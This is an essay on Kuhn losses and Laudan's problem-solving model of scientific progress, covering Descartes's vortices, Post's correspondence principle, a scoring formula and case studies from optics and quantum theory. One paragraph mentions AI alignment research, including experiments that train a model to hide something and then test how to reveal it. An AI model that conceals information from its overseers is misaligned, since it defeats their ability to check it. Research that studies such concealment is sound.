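# Counting Kuhn losses: can scientific progress be measured by problems solved and problems lost?

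## Kuhn loss and why progress might be counted in problems

A Kuhn loss is a problem that an earlier scientific theory solved and its successor does not. The term is named after the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that when scientists replace one fundamental theory with another, they give up some working explanations along with the errors. If so, scientific knowledge does not simply accumulate, and anyone who calls the replacement progress has to say what makes it progress. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed that a science progresses when its theories solve more problems, and more important ones, than their predecessors did, even if some old solutions are lost.

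### Paradigms, normal science and revolutions

Kuhn first defined a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of scientists away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them many problems to solve. Ptolemy's *Almagest* once served as a paradigm in astronomy, and Newton's *Principia* in mechanics. Students learn theory, methods and standards together from such models, so they enter the field already agreeing with their colleagues about what makes a good question and a good answer. Kuhn used the word loosely, and in a 1969 postscript he separated the model solutions from the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. The wider sense includes the standards by which scientists decide whether they have solved a problem, which makes it harder to count solutions.

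Normal science is the research that scientists do under a paradigm. Kuhn compared it to puzzle-solving because researchers pick problems that existing concepts and instruments can probably handle, and expect answers that resemble those the field already has. In the eighteenth century, before Benjamin Franklin, there were nearly as many theories of electricity as there were important experimenters, and they kept arguing over first principles. Franklin's theory ended most of these arguments, so electricians could build special equipment and study selected effects in detail, even though the theory never quite accounted for the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Solutions do accumulate during normal science, much as textbooks suggest.

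A revolution replaces a paradigm, in whole or in part, with one that contradicts it. Scientists usually set aside puzzles they cannot solve. When these puzzles come to threaten the foundations of the field, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm and start looking for alternatives. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, however, scientists in Kuhn's account do not abandon a paradigm until they have another to replace it. Optics has had more than one such revolution. Eighteenth-century physicists took light to be particles, nineteenth-century physicists took it to be waves in a medium, and physicists since Planck and Einstein have taken it to be photons, which have some features of each. Kuhn thought that the paradigms before and after a revolution are partly incommensurable, meaning that they lack a common measure.

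### An explanation that went missing

In the seventeenth century, René Descartes had a theory that explained why the planets all travel round the sun in the same direction. He thought space was full of fine matter turning in enormous whirlpools, or vortices. Physics Today's *Cartesian vortex theory* describes how the particles of this ether were supposed to push on the planets and keep returning them to their orbits. Because a single whirlpool carries everything in it the same way round, the planets would all move in the same direction.

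Newton's law of gravity does not explain why the planets all orbit the sun in the same direction. The law relates the pull on a planet to its distance from the sun, and a planet orbiting the opposite way would obey it equally well. Newton knew this, and in the General Scholium, added to the *Principia* in 1713, he attributed the arrangement of the planets to an intelligent creator. The Cartesians had therefore solved a problem that Newtonian gravity, taken alone, did not.

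That is no reason to bring back the vortices. The lecture slides *Problems of Cartesian physics* list some of their difficulties: the fluid would have to be as thick as hot tar to move a planet, such a fluid would soon stop moving, and the paths of comets made no sense. Newton explained the motion of comets and planets by the same force. Oddly, the slides also count the common direction of planets and moons among Descartes's difficulties, perhaps because of the moons. Descartes gave a planet with moons its own smaller vortex, and nothing obvious compels a small vortex to turn the same way as the large one around it. For the planets alone, crediting Descartes with an explanation seems fair, at least to mechanical intuition, though his vortices never yielded the orbits that astronomers measured.

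The loss was also temporary. Astronomers now explain the planets' common direction by combining Newton's gravity with a history in which the planets formed from one rotating disc of gas and dust. Kuhn gave other cases of recovery. When chemists gave up phlogiston, the supposed principle of combustibility, they lost its explanation of why metals are so alike, but twentieth-century chemists returned to explaining the qualities of substances, this time with quantum mechanics. The number of losses therefore depends on when someone counts them.

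Kuhn also did not separate abandoned questions from lost solutions, as a tally must. Many nineteenth-century physicists tried to design a mechanical medium that could carry light waves. They stopped trying after Maxwell's electromagnetic theory was accepted without one, and their successors no longer thought the question needed an answer. This changed what physicists asked, but it was not a Kuhn loss in the sense used here, because there was no accepted solution to lose.

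### Post's denial

Kuhn wrote of "losses", but the term "Kuhn loss" seems to come from an opponent, Heinz Post, who wanted to show that no such losses occur. Post led a school of philosophers of science at Chelsea College in London and published "Correspondence, Invariance and Heuristics" in 1971. Hartmann (2002), in *On correspondence*, a review of a volume of essays in Post's honour, quotes the contributor Simon Saunders on "what Post calls 'Kuhn-losses'". This is good evidence that Post used the term, but weaker evidence that he invented it.

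Post's General Correspondence Principle requires that any acceptable new theory reduce to its predecessor under the conditions in which tests had confirmed the predecessor. Special relativity is the standard example. Newtonian mechanics gives a body of mass *m* and speed *v* the kinetic energy ½*mv*². Relativity multiplies this by 1 + ¾(*v*/*c*)² plus smaller terms, where *c* is the speed of light. The correction is about 0.75 per cent at a tenth of the speed of light and far too small to notice for a train, so the Newtonian formula still works where there was good reason to trust it.

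Hartmann puts the general thesis in terms of sets. Write O* for the well-confirmed part of the old theory and N* for the well-confirmed part of the new one, after translating between their vocabularies where necessary. Zero Kuhn losses means that

O* ∩ N* = O*,

or in words, that everything in O* is also in N*. Post held that the last three hundred years of physics and chemistry bear this out, and liked to point to the periodic table, which came through the quantum revolution with its pattern intact.

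Quantum mechanics was the one awkward exception to Post's principle, because it does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics. Post argued that quantum mechanics was incomplete and should not count as the successor of classical mechanics. But physicists did accept the theory, so the principle seems hard to defend as a description of history. Post also meant it as a rule for choosing theories, and a rule can still be sound when people break it, but the historical record then no longer gives it much support.

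Hartmann has a more general worry about who decides what goes into O*. Post admitted that the successful part of an old theory may look smaller to supporters of the new theory than it did to those who held the old one. If supporters of the new theory decide what counts as successful, they can exclude the lost explanations and so count no losses. Saunders, who takes Post's side, grants that one can always find some explanation with no exact counterpart in the later theory, but replies that such losses are insignificant. He may be right, but his reply already depends on a judgement about how much different problems matter, and Hartmann suspects him of calling significant only what is known to have survived.

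Kuhn had attacked a similar move in 1962, before Post's article appeared. He argued that if we restrict a theory to the phenomena and the precision it has already handled, no theory that ever worked could be overthrown, including phlogiston theory. He also rejected the claim that relativity contains Newton's laws as a special case. The equations match at low speeds, but Newton's mass is conserved and Einstein's can turn into energy, so the matching symbols stand for different things.

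Post and Kuhn were closer than this suggests. Shan (2022), in *Introduction*, compares Post's thesis with Kuhn's 1970 remark that a new paradigm typically solves all or almost all of the numerical puzzles its predecessor had dealt with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, some of the qualitative, explanatory power may be lost. The vortices fit that description well, because they gave a reason for the direction in which the planets travel, while numerical results in astronomy improved under Newton. Most of the remaining dispute is over whether explanations of that kind were among the old theory's real successes, and I see no way to settle it by looking only at correct predictions.

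### Progress with losses

Kuhn still believed in scientific progress. Kuhn argued that scientists will adopt a new paradigm only if it seems to resolve a well-known problem that nothing else can, and promises to keep a good part of what the field could already do. They will still sustain losses, and their specialty may get narrower. But Kuhn thought that such a community comes close to guaranteeing that the list of solved problems and the precision of the solutions will keep growing.

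This kind of growth does not require a goal. Kuhn compared it to Darwinian evolution, in which organisms become more elaborate and specialised without approaching an ideal form. He suggested that scientists may likewise move away from what they used to know without getting nearer to the truth.

Science therefore doesn't simply accumulate solutions, but the total number of solved problems can still rise. If a new theory loses two solutions and adds six, the net gain is four. That count measures progress only if someone can list the problems and the two lost solutions were not worth more than the six gained. Kuhn supplied no such list for any revolution.

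Kuhn trusted the scientific community to judge whether a revolution had brought progress, and asked what better criterion there could be. But in the same chapter he describes that community as a compromised judge. The winners of a revolution can hardly regard their victory as anything but progress, and they write the textbooks from which the next generation learns. Scientists are also, in Kuhn's words, "peculiarly blind" to what is lost in a revolution, so they are poorly placed to judge whether the gains exceed the losses.

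Kuhn went no further because he held that there are no rules for weighing one puzzle against another. No paradigm solves all the problems it sets, and no two leave the same ones unsolved, so their defenders dispute which problems it is more important to have solved. Kuhn took this to be a question of values that normal science cannot answer. The lack of rules is a serious objection to any mechanical tally, but also to Kuhn's own claim that the total grows, at least where the losses are more than trivial, because that claim presupposes some way of weighing gains against losses.

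### Laudan's proposal

Much earlier philosophy of science assumed that progress requires cumulative retention, the condition that a new theory keeps every solution its predecessor had. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, a reply to critics of his 1977 book, Laudan (1981) took it as established by historical research that new theories often fail this condition. He argued that the assumption mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Keeping every old solution and adding a new one is enough for progress, but a theory can also improve on its predecessor by solving a larger number of important problems, even if it fails to solve some of the old ones.

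Laudan wanted to do without truth as well. Karl Popper and several others had held that successive theories may approach the truth. Laudan objected that it is irrational to pursue a goal if we do not know how to reach it, could not recognise it if we did, and cannot tell whether we are getting closer. Laudan insisted that we could still think that theories are true or false and are meant to describe real things. The argument depends on the premise that there is no usable measure of closeness to truth, which some philosophers reject. In the volume Shan edited, for example, Ilkka Niiniluoto defends estimated truthlikeness as the mark of progress.

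Problems are practical to count because a theory has solved only finitely many of them so far. Popper and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos had wanted to compare theories by their content, roughly everything that follows from them. But infinitely many statements follow from any theory, so Laudan argued that such comparisons work only when one theory implies everything the other does, which hardly ever happens with real rivals. His measure of a theory, its problem-solving effectiveness, counts the problems it has solved, weighted by importance, and makes deductions for its failures and internal difficulties.

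Even with a finite list, counting problems requires a rule for what counts as one problem. Astronomers in Newton's day knew six planets, and explaining why they all orbit in the same direction could count as one problem or six. In 1981 Laudan acknowledged that his approach needed unambiguous criteria for telling problems apart and for weighting them. He listed both among the "promissory notes" for what the approach had yet to supply, and called it a sketch of a model.

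Can anyone make this count for real theories with real losses, and what result would it give in the current dispute over whether empirical alignment research has outperformed agent foundations? Both fields belong to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what idealised agents are and how they could be reliably aligned. Its practitioners ask, for instance, how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. Empirical alignment research uses experiments to study and change the behaviour or internals of trained AI models. A typical project might train a model to hide something and then test which methods reveal it.

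## Laudan's rule and where a lost problem enters it

Laudan's rule compares theories by a kind of scoring. Koertge's (1981) *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, a critical commentary on *Progress and Its Problems*, named two things that lower a theory's score, anomalies and conceptual problems. How the rule treats a Kuhn loss depends mostly on the meaning of "anomaly", a word Laudan used in an unusual way.

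### What counts for and against a theory

For Laudan, an empirical problem is something scientists believe about the world and want explained. The regular fall of heavy bodies is a standard example. The belief may be false, and many facts pose no problem because nobody finds them puzzling. Koertge quotes Laudan's condition that "we must feel that there is a premium on solving it".

Laudan sorted these problems by which theories had solved them (Moser 1991, *Scientific Rationality and Progress*). To solve a problem, a theory must, roughly, imply a description of the puzzling fact, but it need not be true. A problem is solved if at least one theory solves it, and unsolved if none does. It is an anomaly for a theory if a rival solves it and that theory does not. A theory can therefore acquire an anomaly without any new observation, when a rival explains a fact that was already known.

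On Laudan's definition, whether an unsolved problem is an anomaly for a theory depends on what its rival can explain. Worrall (2000), in *Kuhn, Bayes and 'Theory-Choice'*, describes the doubts of David Brewster, a Scottish physicist who still resisted the wave theory of light in the 1830s. Brewster had found that some substances absorb light very selectively. One of them let through red rays whose refractive indices in flint glass were 1.6272 and 1.6274, but stopped the ray at 1.6273. The wave theory could not explain this, and Brewster reasonably thought it a serious difficulty. It was an anomaly in Laudan's sense only if the older theory, that light consists of particles, could explain the effect. Brewster seems to have had no such explanation, only the hope that some heavily revised particle theory would do better.

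Conceptual problems are defects in a theory itself or in how it fits with other beliefs. A theory has an internal conceptual problem if it is vague, circular or inconsistent, and an external one if it conflicts with another doctrine that people have good reason to hold. According to Moser, Laudan counted as conflicts not only contradictions but also cases in which two theories are implausible together, or in which one ought to support the other but is merely compatible with it. Newton's theory of gravity had an external problem because it seemed to let bodies act on each other across empty space, while the mechanical philosophy of the time allowed them to affect each other only by contact.

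Laudan thought that conceptual problems had been at least as important in the history of science as empirical ones. Koertge disagreed, arguing that much of what passes for metaphysical criticism is really logical or empirical criticism. If so, someone careless could count the same fault against a theory twice, under two headings. Koertge also objected that Laudan's rule would mark a theory down for contradicting a well-entrenched political ideology. Laudan replied that such doctrines count only so far as experience supports them. That seems right in principle, but someone still has to decide which doctrines of the time had that support.

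*Laudan's Problem Solving Model* (1993) offers a counterexample from chemistry. Between 1840 and 1885, chemists preferred Liebig's theory of acids, which had three major conceptual problems, to Lavoisier's, which had one. Lavoisier had held that oxygen makes acids acidic, and the one problem was that some acids, such as hydrogen chloride, contain no oxygen. I am not sure the case seriously weakens Laudan's model. Laudan said that conceptual problems count along with everything else, not that the theory with the fewest should win. And the existence of acids without oxygen looks more like an empirical problem, which Liebig solved by making hydrogen the essential ingredient. The case does show that the same difficulty can be classed as conceptual or empirical, and the total may depend on that choice.

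Laudan's overall measure, problem-solving effectiveness, puts the entries together:

effectiveness = solved problems − anomalies − conceptual problems,

where each item counts according to its importance. Unsolved problems do not appear in it at all.

### Progress, acceptance and pursuit

For Laudan, progress is an increase in effectiveness. Laudan cared less about single theories than about research traditions, families of theories that share assumptions about what exists and how to study it. Moser quotes the definition of a tradition as "a set of ontological and methodological do's and don'ts". Nobody can test these directly, so a tradition has to succeed through its theories.

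A tradition can change a good deal and remain the same tradition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of absolute space and time, which Newtonians treated as beyond question in the eighteenth century but not in the nineteenth. A theory can also move from one tradition to another. Lecture slides from NYU mention Sadi Carnot's 1824 account of heat engines, which began in the tradition that treated heat as a fluid and later moved to the one that treats it as the motion of particles. The encyclopedia fairly objects that if everything in a tradition can change, the boundary between one tradition and the next is arbitrary.

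A tradition's adequacy at a given time is the effectiveness of its latest theories. Its general progress is the difference in adequacy between its oldest theories and its newest, and its rate of progress is how quickly its adequacy has changed over a chosen period. Suppose the theories of one tradition scored 10 a century ago, 38 a decade ago and 40 today, while those of a young rival scored 2 a decade ago and 12 today. The older tradition is far more adequate today and has made more general progress, 30 points against 10, but the younger one has improved five times as fast over the last decade.

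Laudan used these figures for two decisions. To accept a theory or tradition is to treat it as the best available, and scientists should accept whichever is most effective. To pursue it is to work on it. Laudan's rule for pursuit, as Moser reports it, is that scientists are always justified in working on a tradition that is progressing faster than its rivals. So a scientist could accept the older tradition in the example and work only on the younger one. The rule doesn't forbid work on a slower tradition. Moser suggests that a scientist might pursue an unacceptable tradition to bring some of its elements into an acceptable one.

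Laudan's main example is Copernicus's theory that the earth goes round the sun. Laudan argued that sixteenth-century astronomers had good reason to work on the theory, but not yet to accept it. On the evidence of the time, it was more rational to accept Ptolemy's system, or Tycho Brahe's, in which the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun. Laudan judged those who accepted Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s the same way. The later success of both theories doesn't count against these judgments, because what it is rational to accept depends on the evidence people have at the time.

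Supporters of the wave theory reasoned in much this way about whether to pursue it. They admitted that they couldn't explain selective absorption, but they had once been unable to explain polarisation too. Augustin Fresnel then explained it by supposing that light waves vibrate across their direction of travel. The revised theory later predicted conical refraction, a previously unknown effect that Humphrey Lloyd confirmed in 1833. Given that record, Baden Powell called the theory's remaining obstacles "the most powerful stimulus to pursue it".

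In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Von Eckardt (1990) raised several objections to the pursuit rule with cognitive science in mind. Moser objects to the measure itself, arguing among other things that the rule rewards makeshift assumptions, since a patch that fixes a single problem raises the score. A patch may also make a theory vaguer or bring it into conflict with other doctrines. Someone scoring the theory who notices this will deduct for it, but nothing guarantees that the deduction will be large enough.

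Moser also objects that the account is circular. Laudan defined rational choice as choice that increases progress, and progress as an increase in problem-solving. But counting solutions already requires standards for what makes a solution rationally adequate. This seems to me a real problem for Laudan's claim to have explained rationality. It is less of a problem for someone who only wants to count solutions and can state a standard at the start and stick to it.

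### A loss counts twice

Most Kuhn losses are what Laudan called non-refuting anomalies, cases in which a theory makes no false prediction but cannot account for something that a rival explains. Caamaño-Alegre (2018), in *Making Sense of Non-Refuting Anomalies*, notes that Laudan identified Kuhn losses with the cases in which the rival is the theory's predecessor. One of Laudan's first examples was the planets' common direction of motion, which Descartes explained and Newton's theory did not.

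Laudan (2000), in *Is Epistemology Adequate to the Task of Rational Theory Evaluation?*, described such a theory as "silent where it should have spoken". In many of the paper's examples, the older theory is the one that lacks an explanation. Geologists who thought that the continents had never moved could not explain why their coastlines fit together, and supporters of a steady-state universe could not explain the background radiation that fills space. The same definition covers these gains for the newer theory as well as its losses.

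A lost problem therefore lowers the new theory's score twice. The new theory has one fewer solution, and it also has an anomaly, because the old theory still solves the problem. A gained problem lowers the old theory's score in the same way.

Laudan never wrote this out as an equation, and what follows is a reconstruction. Let *s* be the number of problems that both theories solve, *g* the number that only the new theory solves, and *l* the number that only the old theory solves. Give every problem the same importance, so that each solution adds one point and each anomaly takes away *k* points. Let *c* be a theory's total deduction for conceptual problems. The scores are then

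new theory: (*s* + *g*) − *kl* − *c*ₙₑw

old theory: (*s* + *l*) − *kg* − *c*ₒₗd

and the new theory's lead, the first score less the second, is

(1 + *k*)(*g* − *l*) − (*c*ₙₑw − *c*ₒₗd).

Problems that both theories solve don't affect the difference between their scores. Suppose the theories share seven solutions, and the new one gains five and loses three. Leaving conceptual problems aside for now, suppose also that each solution adds one point and each anomaly subtracts one. The new theory has twelve solutions and three anomalies, so it scores 9. The old one has ten solutions and five anomalies, so it scores 5. The new theory leads by four points, whereas counting only solutions would put it ahead by two.

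Deducting for anomalies has doubled the lead but could not have reversed it. Since *k* is never negative, 1 + *k* is always positive, so the theory with more solutions stays ahead however heavily anomalies count, leaving conceptual problems aside. This assumes that the deduction for an anomaly is always the same multiple of what its solution is worth. If that multiple varies between anomalies, the result no longer holds in general.

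Conceptual problems can change the winner. Let the new theory's cost it six points and the old theory's only one:

| Cost of an anomaly (*k*) | New theory | Old theory | New theory's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 − 0 − 6 = 6 | 10 − 0 − 1 = 9 | −3 |
| 1 | 12 − 3 − 6 = 3 | 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 12 − 6 − 6 = 0 | 10 − 10 − 1 = −1 | +1 |

The old theory scores higher if each anomaly subtracts less than one and a half points, and the new theory scores higher if it subtracts more. Increasing the deduction to discourage Kuhn losses would therefore help the theory that has them, because its rival has even more anomalies. In effect, the deduction *k* sets how much empirical problems matter compared with conceptual ones.

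The formula also makes Laudan's claim that cumulative retention is sufficient but not necessary for progress more precise. In the example without conceptual problems, the new theory loses three solutions and still scores higher than the old one, so retention isn't necessary. But it is sufficient only if conceptual problems don't grow too much. A theory with one gain, no losses and three extra points of conceptual problems scores one point lower than its predecessor when *k* = 1.

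In the 2000 essay Laudan seemed to want more protection for old solutions than this. He still thought full retention too strong a demand, but wrote that "something close to such cumulativity or retention must be insisted on". The formula contains no such demand. A theory that gains 102 solutions and loses 100 has the same lead as one that gains two and loses none. Perhaps Laudan meant only that large losses should count heavily. They do under the formula, but so do the gains that offset them. Anyone who thinks the first replacement much worse than the second needs to add a separate penalty for losses, or a limit on how many losses a successor may have.

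Another awkward consequence for the rate of progress is that a tradition can go backwards, on Laudan's measure, just because a rival has solved new problems. Before the new theory appeared, the five problems it would solve were merely unsolved, so the old theory in the table scored 10 − 1 = 9. Once the new theory solved them, the old theory's score fell to 4 with *k* = 1, although it had lost none of its solutions and nobody had found a new fault in it.

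### Questions that nobody had answered

This rule attaches no penalty to giving up an unsolved question. When physicists stopped searching for a mechanical medium to carry light, they had no accepted solution to lose, so their decision changes neither *g* nor *l*. Any research community can likewise abandon its hardest open questions without penalty, unless a rival answers them.

Giving up a solved question is different, at least if whoever counts the problems keeps a record of it. Koertge warned that if a problem exists only while people feel it deserves an answer, scientists who lose interest in a question will not feel the loss of its solution. In the example without conceptual problems, removing the three lost problems from the list would raise the new theory's lead from four points to ten.

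Laudan prevented this by counting a problem against a theory if the theory fails to solve it and a rival already has. Earlier astronomical systems had accounted for the daily motion of the heavens, eclipses, and the periods when planets seem to travel backwards, so Brahe's new system had to deal with all of these whether or not he found them interesting. A count of Kuhn losses needs this stricter reading.

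The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought Laudan's rule gave unsolved problems too little weight. Caamaño-Alegre reports his counterexample, the orbit of Mercury. From the middle of the nineteenth century, Newtonian astronomers knew that the planet's point of closest approach to the sun shifts slightly faster than they could explain. No rival theory accounted for the excess until Einstein's general relativity in 1915, so on Laudan's definition it was not an anomaly for Newton's theory until then, although astronomers had worried about it for decades.

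Laudan answers, in a note to the 2000 essay, that a phenomenon no theory explains counts equally against all of them and so makes no difference. This is right for ranking theories, because taking a point from every score leaves the order unchanged. Laudan was interested only in rankings. Kline (1988), in *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, quotes the principle that "All evaluations of research traditions and theories must be within a comparative context." But people also want to know how far they can trust the best theory they have, and the anomaly in Mercury's orbit mattered for that purpose long before 1915.

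Caamaño-Alegre would therefore drop the requirement that a rival has solved the problem, and instead expect a theory to explain phenomena that resemble its standard applications or have a close causal connection with them. Newtonian mechanics would have to explain the direction in which the planets travel, since any likely cause would involve forces acting on bodies, which is the theory's subject. A theory could then have anomalies even without competitors. However, this criterion requires a judgement about resemblance that Laudan's definition avoids. It is also unnecessary for counting Kuhn losses, because a rival has always solved a lost problem.

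### Krips's objection

In *Some Problems for "Progress and Its Problems"*, Krips (1980) denied that Laudan had discovered a new class of anomalies, and thought that traditional accounts of evidence could already deal with them. As Caamaño-Alegre reconstructs the argument, a fact can count against a theory even if the theory doesn't contradict it. If, given everything else we know, we can explain the fact only by rejecting some hypothesis, then that hypothesis is probably false.

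Laudan replied in a short discussion note, *Anomalous Anomalies* (1981), and came back to the subject in 2000 with an argument about probability. Take a theory *T* and a phenomenon *p*, and suppose that *T* does not bear on *p* at all, so that *p* is exactly as probable given *T* as it was anyway. By Bayes' theorem,

P(*T* | *p*) = P(*p* | *T*) P(*T*) / P(*p*) = P(*T*).

Learning *p* doesn't change the probability of *T*. Yet scientists do count it against a theory when it doesn't address a fact like *p*, so Laudan concluded that they must want something besides truth.

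The mathematics is correct, but silence in the ordinary sense rarely meets the condition. Suppose there are only two theories, equally probable at the start. One implies that all six known planets travel in the same direction. The other implies nothing about direction, so each planet is equally likely to go either way, and the chance that all six agree is 1 in 32. Once astronomers see that they do agree, the second theory's silence lowers its probability from one half to 1 in 33 under the ordinary rules of probability, even though it has made no false prediction. So Krips seems to be right about theories that are real competitors.

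Laudan's position is stronger where the missing explanation can be added to the existing theory. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed an early version of the rotating-disc explanation in 1796, and Caamaño-Alegre points out that it gave up none of Newton's mechanics. The planets' agreement had made it improbable that their directions were unrelated, but Newton's law of gravity didn't depend on that idea. Newtonian physics was incomplete before Laplace, and a reader could think so while being quite confident that the law was true. Laudan's general point also holds, because we are surer that the sun rose this morning than we are of any grand theory, yet nobody would accept that fact as a replacement for astronomy.

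Whether the category of non-refuting anomalies was new makes little difference to the count itself. Caamaño-Alegre notes that Krips and Musgrave both accepted such anomalies as real empirical problems, so a Kuhn loss is counted either way. The disagreement does affect how much to deduct. If a loss matters only because it makes the new theory less likely to be true, the deduction should be very small when a compatible addition could repair the loss. If scientists also value coverage for its own sake, as Laudan thought, there should be some deduction until somebody makes the repair, as Laplace later did for Newton's theory, though Newton's readers in 1713 could not have known that he would.

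## Choosing what to compare and dividing it into problems

The formula for a new theory's lead requires the numbers of problems gained and lost. Counting them requires deciding which theories to compare and at what date, and how to divide what each theory explains into separate problems. Laudan gave some guidance on choosing the theories and the date, but almost none on how to divide explanations into problems.

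### Which version of a theory

A general theory explains very little on its own. Newton's laws don't imply where Uranus will be next month without a list of the bodies that pull on it. With the seven planets known in the early nineteenth century, the laws gave the wrong orbit. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier added an eighth planet, which corrected the orbit and led astronomers to Neptune. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, treats this as a change within one framework, unlike the change from Newton's physics to Einstein's, which replaced the laws. Anyone counting problems has to specify which added assumptions belong to each theory, because "Newton's theory" failed to explain the orbit of Uranus in 1840 but explained it in 1846.

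Laudan usually compared research traditions because, as Koertge explains, particular theories tend to be short-lived while traditions persist. But according to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model*, the end of Laudan's 1977 book suggests that his model also applies to parts of theories, even to single auxiliary assumptions. The number of losses can depend on whether we compare traditions, theories, or parts of theories.

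Physics before 1925 provides an example. In the old quantum theory, electrons obeyed Newton's mechanics but could follow only certain orbits. The theory had to explain anomalous dispersion. The refractive index of a material usually rises with the frequency of the light, but in some ranges it falls. Nineteenth-century theories had correctly placed these ranges around the frequencies that the material absorbs. The first quantum accounts, which Peter Debye and others published between 1915 and 1917, placed them around the quite different frequencies at which the electrons orbit. Midwinter and Janssen (2012), in *Kuhn Losses Regained*, count this as a Kuhn loss. In 1924 Hendrik Kramers recovered the correct result with a formula he developed within the old quantum theory. So there is a loss if we compare the nineteenth-century theories with Debye's account, but not if we compare them with the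 old quantum theory in its latest form.

A larger unit therefore tends to hide losses that somebody later repaired. But crediting a tradition with everything that any of its theories ever explained would be a mistake. Debye's account and Kramers's formula, for example, contradict each other, so nobody could hold both. Laudan avoids this problem by scoring a tradition on its latest theories. The two sides also need to be units of the same kind. Comparing a single treatise by Descartes with two centuries of Newtonian physics would give only the Newtonians time to repair their losses.

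### When to count

In *Towards a Richer Model of Man*, the historian Westman (1981) pointed out that asking how well one tradition does against another raises the question of when to compare them. He found three possible times in Laudan's book: as soon as anyone knows of the new theory, perhaps five or ten years later, and long after the old theory has been abandoned.

Westman's test case was Copernicus, who published his theory in 1543. It explained why the planets sometimes seem to travel backwards, why Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun, and what order the planets are in. But it required a moving earth, which contradicted the accepted physics of Aristotle. Westman counted only ten people who accepted the theory before 1600, among them Kepler and Galileo. By Laudan's rule, they were right to work on it but irrational to accept it. Tycho Brahe and the Jesuit astronomers who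 followed him would rank highest. Brahe adopted Copernicus's order for Mercury and Venus but kept the earth still. Westman wrote "Good Laudanites, the Jesuits!" to point out that this result was embarrassing for Laudan's rule.

Laudan replied that Westman was probably right about the Jesuits, since sixteenth-century astronomers had only the evidence of their own time. That answers the charge, but Westman made a better point in a note. Laudan had said that the evidence later changed dramatically, without saying when. Galileo's discoveries with the telescope helped Brahe's system as much as Copernicus's. If the decisive change came only with Newton's *Principia* in 1687, everyone who accepted Copernicus's theory in the 140 years before was premature, including the people who did most to develop it. A usable method of counting should give the date when Copernicus's theory moved ahead, and neither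 Laudan nor Westman worked out that date.

A count on the day a new theory appears will usually favour the old one, because scientists have had longer to solve problems with it. Shan's *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress* discusses an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird in which a new theory replaces an old one despite still solving fewer problems. On Laudan's measure, this change is a step backwards, even if the new theory would have solved more problems than the old one a few years later.

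A comparison needs two dates, one for the theories and one for the evidence. Another case from Midwinter and Janssen shows why. When an electric field acts on a gas whose molecules have a positive and a negative end, such as hydrogen chloride, the strength of the response depends on a number that the American physicist John Van Vleck called *C*. Classical physics gave *C* = 1/3 for almost any model of the molecule. In the old quantum theory, Wolfgang Pauli got 1.54 in 1921 and Linus Pauling got 4.57 in 1926. Later in 1926, the new quantum mechanics gave 1/3 again. Van Vleck, one of the physicists who derived the restored value, called the intervening results "wonderful nonsense".

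Hardly anyone had thought so at the time. Pauli reported his figure without concern and proposed an experiment to decide between it and the classical one. The two values of *C* implied different separations between the charges in the molecule, and this separation could not be greater than the distance between the nuclei. C. T. Zahn took up the proposal in 1924, but found that the upper limit was six times the classical value and thirteen times the quantum value, so it ruled out neither. Reliable measurements in favour of 1/3 seem to have come only after the new theory had restored it. Whether there was a loss therefore depends on both dates:

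| Theories compared | Evidence used | Is *C* = 1/3 a lost solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Classical physics and the old quantum theory | As of 1925 | No, because no measurement favoured 1/3 |
| Classical physics and the old quantum theory | As of 1932 | Yes |
| Classical physics and the new quantum mechanics | As of 1932 | No, because the new theory also gives 1/3 |

Only the first row matters for judging what scientists should have accepted in 1925, but working out what the old quantum theory actually got wrong requires the second.

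When a new theory recovers a lost solution, the problem counts as shared instead of lost. In the earlier example, with seven shared problems, five gained and three lost, the new theory led by four points when each anomaly subtracted one point. If it recovers one loss, the numbers become eight, five and two, and the lead rises to six. Recovery can also help a theory that was replaced. Liebig's theory of acids replaced Lavoisier's, but *Laudan's Problem Solving Model* finds that the merits of Lavoisier's theory are revived in the modern Lux–Flood classification, which defines an acid as a substance that takes up oxide ions.

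### Infinite contents and finite lists

After choosing the theories and the dates, we still have to measure how much each theory explains. Popper's measure is content, but every theory has infinitely many consequences, so we can compare two theories only by asking whether one's set of consequences contains the other's. Worrall, following three articles that Adolf Grünbaum published in 1976, explains why neither set can contain the other for rivals like Newton's theory and Einstein's.

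Newton's and Einstein's theories contradict each other. Each theory is one of its own consequences, so neither theory's consequences can include all of the other's unless it is inconsistent. Considering only observable consequences doesn't help, because the theories disagree about some of those too. The same difficulty arises even with the discovery of Neptune, because the claim that there are eight planets contradicts the claim that there are seven. Popper also suggested measuring content by problems, but Worrall notes that this amounts to turning each consequence into a question, which leaves as many problems as there were consequences.

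Worrall thinks something can be saved. Galileo's law gives a falling body a constant acceleration. In Newton's theory the acceleration increases slightly as the body falls, which contradicts Galileo's law. But over the height of the Tower of Pisa the increase is only about 0.002 per cent. Newton's theory therefore implies a replacement for Galileo's law that no one dropping weights from the tower could distinguish from the original, and we can say that Newton's theory includes this replacement. This approach works well when the new theory very nearly keeps the old results, but it can't help with a Kuhn loss, where the new theory has nothing close to the old explanation.

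Laudan gives theories credit for the problems they solve, and Koertge asked whether each theory solves an infinite number. She suspected that he had inherited this trouble from Popper. She saw that Laudan could escape it by counting only what people find puzzling, because nobody can be puzzled by more than a few things at a time, but then the count would depend on what scientists happened to care about.

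Laudan answered instead that a theory gets credit only for states of affairs that it implies and people have already observed. There are finitely many of these, so we can compare two rivals' totals even if neither theory includes the other.

This gets rid of the infinities, but observed states of affairs can still be divided into problems in more than one way. If an astronomer has recorded the position of Mars on 900 nights, a theory that implies all the positions can be counted as solving one problem about the path of Mars, or 900 problems about where it was each night. Both counts are finite and cover the same observations. Laudan thought Bayesian methods might help supply the missing criteria for telling problems apart, although he complained that they "generally seem to beg more questions than they clarify".

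### One problem or two

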